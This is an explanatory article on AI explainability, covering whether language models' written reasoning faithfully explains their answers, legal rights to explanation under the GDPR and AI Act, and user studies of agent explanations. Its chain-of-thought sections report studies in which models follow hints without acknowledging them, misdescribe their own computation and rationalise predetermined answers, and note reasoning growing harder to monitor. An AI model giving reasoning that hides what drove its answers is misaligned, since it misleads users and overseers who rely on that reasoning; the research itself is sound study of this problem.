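None of these models yet explains an agent's choices over a long task. Most of the weight-sparse models can take in only 256 tokens at a time, far fewer than the log of a flight-booking agent contains. In a comment on the announcement of OpenAI's work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions". Such goals and principles presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if all goes well, and think people may need AI to interpret them. They acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

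Steerling-8B is closer to a usable agent, but Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions on examples that don't involve tools, and mentions agents only as a future application. Its explanations would also need to change. For the airline agent that wrote down the 15th instead of the 16th, a list of concepts behind the token "15" might include travel and dates, but these would have supported "16" just as well. The named concepts mostly describe what a text is about, not what the agent was trying to achieve. And since each token has its own sum, a long run would produce thousands of local explanations that someone would still have to combine.

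Gao and colleagues propose a more limited option, which is to build a sparse model with bridges to an ordinary one for a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or the pursuit of a goal. So far, their bridge experiments have dealt with quotation marks and colons.

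## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its actions

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before acting, without any change to the network. This text looks like an explanation, and it often names a goal, such as finding the customer a flight on the 15th. A language model generates each token from all the text so far, so the written reasoning becomes part of the input that leads to the action. Written reasoning therefore looks intrinsic under the source test, which classifies an explanation as intrinsic if it is part of what decides the action.

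A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can still read the original question, and may take its answer directly from there. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, describes an early experiment as rejecting the "naive" picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. If the model would have given the same answer without the written reasoning, that reasoning is only a post-hoc justification, even though it comes before the answer.

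### Reasoning that a task requires

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. Similarly, most people can give the square root of 144 from memory but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on an easy problem. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, and the model still answered 12, so it did not need the written step. Barez and colleagues accept that on harder tasks the reasoning can be a real part of the computation, and they favour judging its faithfulness task by task. Which tasks need written reasoning also changes, since newer models can solve more problems without it, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability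 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

When a model does better by writing out its reasoning, the improvement may not come from the content of that reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. In other experiments, models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Extra tokens let a model do more computation, whatever their content. A better test of whether the content matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may change its answer for that reason.

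### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

Researchers often assume that written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve such reasoning. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine, a method or safety argument relied on the reasoning as an account of the model's computation.

They propose four conditions that the text would have to meet. Their example is a request for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model uses Pythagoras' theorem to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, then adds the sides to get 30 cm. (The last two failures in the table are invented.)

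| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle answer could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | One step gives the hypotenuse as 16 cm, but a later step uses 13 cm anyway |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the reasoning given | The prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the 32 without saying so |
| Completeness | The text includes every factor critical to the answer | The model remembers the 5-12-13 triangle, but the text mentions only Pythagoras |
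| Soundness | The steps meet proper standards, such as those of logic | The model adds the legs to get a hypotenuse of 17 cm |

Soundness, unlike the other three conditions, does not bear directly on faithfulness. If a model really did add the legs, and wrote that it had, its explanation would be faithful even though its answer was wrong. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

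In one case, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. They found features that work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate the sum. When asked how it got its answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

That description is sound, since carrying gives the right answer, but incomplete because it leaves out the lookup table. Barez and colleagues say that such shortcuts violate completeness, and that the first two conditions can still hold if the written steps affect the answer. Here the written steps could not have affected the answer, because the model gave them on request after answering. The example is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own computation, but weaker evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer.

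### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer explains that answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably made the difference, so complete reasoning would have to mention it. Barez and colleagues report that in the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025.

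*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger version of this experiment on 12 open-weight models trained to reason at length, the newest from early 2026. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Across the kinds of hint, the rate ranged from 35.5%, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, to 79.4%, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

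DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier result. The increase does not mean the model became more faithful. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model.

The scoring method makes a large difference too. Young also tried a method that first searched for telltale phrases and used language models only for the remaining cases. For hints from the professor, this gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge. The search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

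Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, especially on questions where the model was close to guessing. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be correct, but the test would count it as unfaithful.

### Answers that researchers can predict before the reasoning

Hint experiments use a model's behaviour to infer that something besides the text influenced its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models before they had written any reasoning at all. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about someone using an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the network's activity at the final colon. From 500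 training questions for each task, they computed

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average activity on questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the average for "no". This gives a simple probe, in which the more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction $w$, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

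The researchers measured the probe's accuracy by the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, they took 50 correct answers per task and replaced the model's reasoning either with three dots or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Probe score | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
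|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic puzzles | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did best on tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and worst on the logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. This fits the distinction between reasoning that a task requires and reasoning that accompanies an answer.

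The result also depends on how researchers edit the reasoning. On the anachronism questions, removing the model's reasoning changed almost none of its answers, but supplying misleading reasoning changed 70% of them. An edit can therefore show that written reasoning can affect an answer even if the model's own reasoning made no difference.

Cox and colleagues tested whether $w$ influences the answer by adding a multiple of it to the network's activity at every token after the prompt. In every combination of model and task, this flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Random directions typically flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model had started guessing.

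Sometimes the model invented facts to support its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model classified the reasoning for 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

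These results do not quite establish that the models had settled on an answer in advance. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they were still adding $w$ while the model wrote its final answer, so they may partly have been pushing it towards a particular word. The probe may also have succeeded for another reason, since Cox and colleagues think that it picks up general concepts such as "implausible". If such a concept is already active when the model reads about an iPhone in 1945, the answer is easy to predict, but the model might still go on to use the concept in its reasoning.

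The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in the study trained to reason at length. Except on anachronisms, the probe was much less accurate than for the other models, and adding $w$ had a negligible effect compared with random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested three models, one of which (Qwen-3-8B) has a reasoning mode, on questions that contained hints. They kept only the cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, their probes could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, could after reading the finished reasoning. The probes may have detected a rationalisation in advance. They may also have detected that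 the model was unsure, since an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint.

Another probe predicted which option the hint favoured. It was accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and more accurate again towards the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the written reasoning never mentions the hint.

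### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They argue that a network does many things in parallel, so any short account in words has to leave some of them out. They were responding to work that included an earlier version of *Cot Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025).

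They examined cases where small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and measured two effects of the hint on the probability $p$ of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad\text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $x_h$ is the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the reasoning the model writes without and with the hint. As an invented example, suppose a model gives B a probability of 20% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 45%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 20% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

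With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The unmentioned hint influenced the answer partly through the written reasoning, so the reasoning was not just a justification added after the decision. When the hint gave the answer in a metadata tag, the direct effect was usually larger. For Qwen-3-32B, a bigger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

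A positive indirect effect is limited evidence that the individual steps matter, because pasted reasoning that concludes with B could raise the probability of B even if the earlier steps had no effect. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

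They also sampled the reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the models often leave the hint out for brevity. But a model that mentions the hint in only one run in ten would still have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A user normally sees only one run, and it doesn't help them that another run might have mentioned the professor.

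Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not prove written reasoning unfaithful. They are right that reasoning can omit a hint and still help produce the answer, which satisfies the condition Barez and colleagues call causal dependence. But Barez and colleagues also require completeness for critical factors, and a hint that changed the answer is surely one. For someone who wants to know why the model chose B over C, reasoning that omits the professor leaves out the most important part of the explanation, even if every step in it had some effect.

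METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 reply that reasoning can be informative even where it is unfaithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) supports this view with evidence from a similar set of 10,506 answers given after a hint. The reasoning contained words connected with the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for the final answers. In 55.4% of cases, such words appeared only in the reasoning. The keyword search may exaggerate the gap, because the reasoning is much longer and the keywords include common words such as "consistent" and "evaluation". Still, someone who reads only the final answer will probably miss a lot of relevant information.

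Unfaithful reasoning can also help people judge whether an answer is correct. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then supports it with textbook reasoning. A doctor can check that reasoning and may find it useful, even though it doesn't show how the model reached the diagnosis. But they warn that the doctor may trust the model too much, and that the reasoning can hide systematic errors.

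### Written reasoning in agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with a few possible answers, which a model can often answer without working anything out. An agent on a long task needs its own notes more. In the airline example, the wrong date in the agent's notes helps explain the later booking, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that date.

Other parts of the same text may have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the agent writes that it is choosing a flight because the flight is the cheapest, but it would have chosen the first flight on the list whatever the prices were. The stated reason is local and goal-directed, and the flight may even be the cheapest, but the agent did not book it because of its price.

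By the definition used here, written reasoning is therefore close to an intrinsic explanation when the model's decision depends on the text, and effectively post-hoc when the model would have acted the same way without it. It is not fully intrinsic even in the first case, because nothing in the network's design keeps the text readable. Models write readable text mainly because they learned from human writing, and training that rewards only correct answers can make it less readable. Young mentions DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way and whose reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

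Researchers can test whether a line of the agent's written reasoning affected an action by rerunning the agent with that line changed, but the anachronism results suggest that they should also try removing it.

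## Who is said to need local or global explanations, and what the law requires

A developer can edit an agent's reasoning and rerun the agent, but a loan applicant it rejects depends on whatever explanation the bank provides. Researchers often claim that people affected by a decision need local explanations, while regulators, managers and scientists need global ones.

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, base this claim on the level at which people work. A compliance officer has to check that a system is fair and valid overall, which no single case can establish, while an applicant or a caseworker wants to know about one case. Bell and colleagues add that an auditor may want to inspect both individual cases and the whole system. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, match local explanations to physicians and global ones to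 scientists. They expect developers to want both, local ones for debugging unusual cases and global ones for improving parts of the model.

Their main example is a system that Portugal's employment agency uses to predict who will stay unemployed for a year or more. Job counsellors saw the factors that had most affected each person's score, and policy officials received a bias audit of the whole system. This fits the claim, except that the developers prepared nothing for the unemployed people, even though someone rated as low-risk might want to challenge the rating to get more help.

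The claim that different people need different kinds of explanation has less evidence than its popularity suggests. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers and found that different research fields use different explanation methods, which they take as support for the claim. But researchers may choose methods for reasons other than people's needs. Calderon and Reichart themselves suggest that researchers outside natural language processing often choose SHAP and LIME because the software is easy to use.

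Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, distinguish developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Developers and theorists mostly want to know whether a system was built correctly, so they look at its inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what it does, and post-hoc explanations are often enough for that. An insurer's director and its clients both count as users, so this division does not match the common claim, which would give the director global explanations and the clients local ones. Preece and colleagues also propose explanations in layers, with the most global layer meant to assure users and ethicists that the system generally does the right thing.

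### What interviews found

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, asked roughly thirty people from some twenty organisations how they used explanations. The main users of local explanations were engineers and data scientists, who checked models before releasing them. Of the eight uses the paper tabulates, five were for engineers, three were for loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none were for the people affected by the decisions.

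The engineers often used local explanations to judge whether a model relied on sensible features, which is a global question. At lenders advised by one company, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to see whether a credit model used the same features a person would. The company hoped to give the analysts an overall view by averaging these values over everyone refused a loan. Another company, which detects drivers' facial expressions, could check the saliency maps for one video but found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames.

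None of the people interviewed had deployed a global explanation, though some had studied them. Bhatt and colleagues chose to focus on local methods, so their study is weak evidence of how much demand there was for global ones. It also shows who received explanations, which can differ from who needed them. Some organisations withheld explanations because they were disputed by experts, took too long to compute, or might reveal private training data. Practice may have changed since 2020.

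Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems. All but two had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation. The interviewees talked more about how a system works than about why it made a particular decision. One developer said that seeing enough specific examples let them accept a general explanation. Many wanted to see edge cases, unusual situations in which a system starts to fail. An edge case involves a single decision, but it also shows the limits of what the system can do. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people benefit when local and global explanations are linked.

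Only about half of the participants expressed interest in receiving explanations. Others preferred to try the system themselves or talk to its developers, and they often cared more about the data than about the model.

The preference for global explanations may partly reflect the interview questions, several of which asked about "how AI systems work". The participants were also all experienced professionals with postgraduate degrees. The interviews are good evidence that a job title does not determine the scope of the explanation someone wants, but they don't show what a refused loan applicant would want. In the Portuguese case, the counsellors became more confident but made slightly worse decisions, so people may not benefit even from the explanations they supposedly need.

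In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues suggest describing people by what they know and what they are trying to do. They distinguish formal knowledge, such as the mathematics of a model, from practical skill with tools and from personal experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. They list people's aims separately, from long-term goals to immediate tasks. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnosis, for example, but they have different medical knowledge and different decisions to make.

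This approach can also distinguish between two people in the same role. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants. One wants to know how to qualify next time, so she needs an explanation of her own case. The other suspects that the bank turns down people from his neighbourhood, so he needs figures on many decisions. Their aims determine the scope of the explanation. Their knowledge affects how the bank should present it, since both know their own finances well but may not know what a Shapley value is.

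### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an agent built on a language model to process loan applications. The agent reads an applicant's documents, looks up her credit history, writes down the figures and sends them to a calculator. The bank refuses loans whose repayments would take more than 35% of the applicant's income. She earns €3,200 a month and the repayments would be €900 a month, or 28% of her income. But the agent misreads a payslip and writes down €2,300, so the repayments come out at 39%. The agent recommends a refusal, and a loan officer signs it.

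Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, list questions that people may want a system to answer. About a single case, someone can ask "why?", "why not?", "what if?" or "how to be?", meaning what would have to change to get a different result. About the system as a whole, they can ask how it works and how well it works. The four people in the loan case might ask:

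| Who asks | Question | What the question concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me? | One decision (local) |
| Applicant | What would I have to change to get the loan? | One decision (local) |
| Applicant | Does the bank refuse people like me more often? | The system (global) |
| Loan officer | Which facts led to this recommendation? | One decision (local) |
| Loan officer | In what kinds of case is the agent unreliable? | The system (global) |
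| Developer | At which step did the wrong income appear? | The whole run |
| Developer | How often does the agent misread payslips? | The system (global) |
| Auditor | Did the agent follow the lending rules throughout this case? | The whole run |
| Auditor | Are errors more common for some groups of applicants? | The system (global) |
| Auditor | Is the agent trying to assess whether people can repay, or to finish cases quickly? | The agent's goal |

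The answer to the local question "what would I have to change?" is that, with repayments of €900, an income of about €2,572 would have been enough. The applicant would see at once that something was wrong, because she earns more than that. The loan officer might not notice, since "income too low" correctly describes the calculator's result. The cause lies earlier in the run, as in the airline example.

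Winikoff and colleagues also recommend recording whether an explanation indicates how far it generalises. The €2,572 figure holds only for this loan and credit history. An applicant who took it as the bank's general minimum income could misjudge her next application.

The auditor's question about the agent's goal is also global, because it concerns the agent's behaviour across many cases. The applicant could ask a local version, such as what the agent was trying to achieve when it took that figure from her payslip. The log might not be enough to answer either question, since an agent that always copies the first number it finds may be saving time or just reading badly. The auditor could test this by giving the agent payslips with the numbers in a different order, and by changing how much it gains from finishing quickly.

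### The GDPR and the ruling on credit scores

Laws also vary in scope. Bell and colleagues note that US lenders must give a specific reason for refusing a loan, which is a local explanation, while New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, which cover the whole system. In the EU, the main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the newer AI Act.

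Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation that processes their data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It covers at least decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, which is not binding. In 2022, Bell and colleagues reported that legal scholars were still debating when this right applied and what counted as an explanation.

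The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) itself gives people a right to an explanation. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although it had actually assessed her as not creditworthy.

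An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the woman who was scored needed the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The firm would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead ruled that the firm has to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the firm must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

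Bell and colleagues classify the right to explanation as local. This is mostly correct, but the Court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. The bank would have to explain how its agent uses an applicant's data to reach a decision, but the ruling gives the applicant no obvious right to learn how often the agent misreads other people's payslips.

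The ruling does not require a built-in explanation. A bank could find out what would have changed the result by rerunning a black box with different inputs. But the words "actually applied" imply that a plausible explanation is not enough if it misdescribes what happened. This is a problem for a bank that wants to send applicants the agent's written reasoning, because that reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision. Sending the full log would not help, since the Court rejected detailed descriptions of every step.

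The applicant would also have a right under Article 15 to see her personal data and check that it is correct. The €2,300 in the agent's notes presumably counts as such data. Together, the €2,572 figure and the agent's record of her income would reveal the mistake, even if the bank's explanation did not mention the payslip.

If the loan officer who signed the decision really assessed the application, the bank could argue that this part of the GDPR does not apply because the decision was not fully automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The bank's argument would therefore be weak if the officer signs whatever the agent recommends.

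A company cannot simply refuse to explain because its method is a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access in such cases.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists uses classified as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud.

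Article 13, as adopted in 2024, sets out what the *provider* of a high-risk system must do for the *deployer*. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which is the bank in the loan case, uses it. The provider must design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The bank doesn't have to ask for this information, and the article gives applicants no right to it. Most of this information is global, although the bank must also be able to interpret individual outputs.

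Of the three provisions, Article 13 comes closest to requiring a built-in explanation, because it applies to how providers design their systems. But it requires a result without prescribing a method, so a provider could try to comply by supplying a black box with a well-tested post-hoc tool. Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more specific, since the act presumes that systems meeting them comply with the corresponding rules. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, only one of these standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

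Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a right to a local explanation, and the article does not require the explanation to be intrinsic.

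Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help the applicant even if the loan officer had carefully reviewed her case. The bank would have to explain, for instance, that the agent calculated what share of her income the repayments would take and recommended a refusal, and that the officer accepted the recommendation. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

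Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 113, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws. Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. The original date for Article 86 is 2 August 2026.

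| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled to the information | The person whose data the organisation uses | The deployer, without having to ask | The person affected by the decision |
| One decision or the system | Mainly one decision, including how the system used the person's data | Mainly the system | One decision |
| Is a built-in explanation required? | No | No, but the design must let deployers interpret the output | No |
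| Applies to credit scoring from | 2018 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute until December 2027 |

The date Article 86 starts to apply is open to dispute because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Even if that argument fails, the bank may have to explain a decision before its supplier has any duty under Article 13 to help it interpret the system's output. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would therefore be safer requesting an explanation under the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough to qualify.

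## What experiments show about local and global explanations

Under the GDPR and the AI Act, applicants get mainly local explanations and deployers get mainly global ones, but neither law establishes which kind helps people understand a system. Researchers have tested this, usually by dividing volunteers into groups, showing each group a different explanation of the same system, and asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know.

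### Clips and saliency maps in Pac-Man

Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents. One received the game's usual points, one received points only for power pills, and one received a large extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers recruited 133 people online and showed each person five short clips of every agent. Half of the participants saw high-stakes moments chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and the others saw random moments. Within each half, some saw plain video and others saw video overlaid with a green saliency map.

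No group received only local explanations, because any choice of moments already conveys something about the agent's general behaviour.

In one task, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy, such as power pills or ghosts, and gained or lost points for each. In another, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus if they chose the agent with the higher average score.

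| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | High-stakes clips | High-stakes clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, high-stakes clips raised the object score from 1.5 to 2.5 (p = 0.008, meaning that if the clips made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 8 of 1,000 studies). The increase was larger with maps. High-stakes clips also helped people choose the better agent, although this difference was significant only without maps.

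The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The effect was closest to significance when people chose between agents using random clips with maps (p = 0.062). People who saw maps on high-stakes clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088).

The maps may have misled people who saw random clips, since those who saw the clips with maps had an object score only half as high as those who saw them without. The researchers tested only for an improvement, but a test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.07. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also looked similar for some different actions, which limited their use for explaining why the agent chose one move over another.

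People who saw saliency maps more often mentioned that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw high-stakes clips more often identified its goal. Huber and colleagues conclude that saliency maps show what an agent attends to and strategy summaries show what it intends. The object task put the maps at a disadvantage. The three agents differed in their goals and apparently did not look directly at the objects they were pursuing, so even an accurate map might not have revealed the right answer.

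### Reward bars in Pac-Man and on a highway

Septon and colleagues used a similar design but replaced the maps with bar charts of the decomposed rewards. After screening, 127 participants assessed simulated driving agents and 159 assessed Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speeding up and changing lanes, participants had to say which one the agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither.

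People who saw reward bars gave more correct answers in both driving (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and Pac-Man (p < 0.001). High-stakes clips alone helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Overall, reward bars worked about as well on random moments as on high-stakes ones.

The combination seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, 55% of people who saw high-stakes moments ranked these two correctly, compared with 44% of those who saw random moments, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap a lot (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%). Without bars, the figures were 26% for high-stakes clips and 18% for random clips. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so the clips alone may have misled people. For a Pac-Man agent with close priorities, the two groups that saw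 high-stakes moments did best, but at 30% and 31% they did no better than guessing.

The bars had an advantage because the questions were about rewards, which the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, and the bars show the parts of those same Q-values. The driving result is better evidence because its correct answers followed from the points the agents earned in training.

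### Three distinctions varied at once

The choice of moments mattered more than the local explanation in the study by Huber and colleagues, while the local explanation mattered more in the study by Septon and colleagues. These results are compatible, because the studies agreed where they made the same comparison. Both compared high-stakes clips with random clips in Pac-Man without any local explanation, and both found that high-stakes clips helped. They then tested different local explanations, asked different questions, and used different formats. Huber and colleagues showed maps that changed constantly as the video played, while Septon and colleagues showed bars alongside still images.

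Saliency maps and reward bars are both local explanations, but they differ on the other two distinctions. Saliency maps are post-hoc and do not show the agent's goal, while reward bars are intrinsic and goal-directed because they show what the agent expects to gain. If reward bars are more helpful than saliency maps, either difference could be the reason.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have worked better partly because they reflect the agent's real decision-making. But participants couldn't see where the bars came from, and a chart from a separate predictor would have looked the same. Building the explanation into the agent could have helped participants only by making the numbers more accurate, which the study did not test.

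Other experiments cover some of the missing combinations. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed 81 people high-stakes moments from three Pac-Man agents. Some also saw versions of the screen that a neural network had altered so that the agent would supposedly make a different move. Participants had to identify the object that each agent focused on. Those who saw the altered screens averaged 1.65 out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the originals (p = 0.001). A local explanation can therefore help people recognise an agent's priorities even if it is post-hoc and does not mention a goal.

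However, these explanations were often wrong. When the researchers fed such altered screens to the three agents, they made the intended move only 46% to 59% of the time. People can apparently learn something true about an agent from explanations that are only partly faithful, so a good score in a user study does not show that the explanations are faithful.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested a local explanation that is post-hoc but cites the agent's aims. The agent had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. For the local explanation, two networks trained separately from the agent estimated how much reward and risk would follow from each action. The global explanation was a graph of the agent's typical situations and moves, labelled in English. The researchers divided 270 people into nine groups and asked them, for example, why the agent had chosen an action and whether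 it would reach the target safely.

| | Local values | Global graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under attack, no safety mechanism | 48% correct | 60% | 60% |
| Agent under attack, with a safety mechanism | 69% correct | 74% | 77% |

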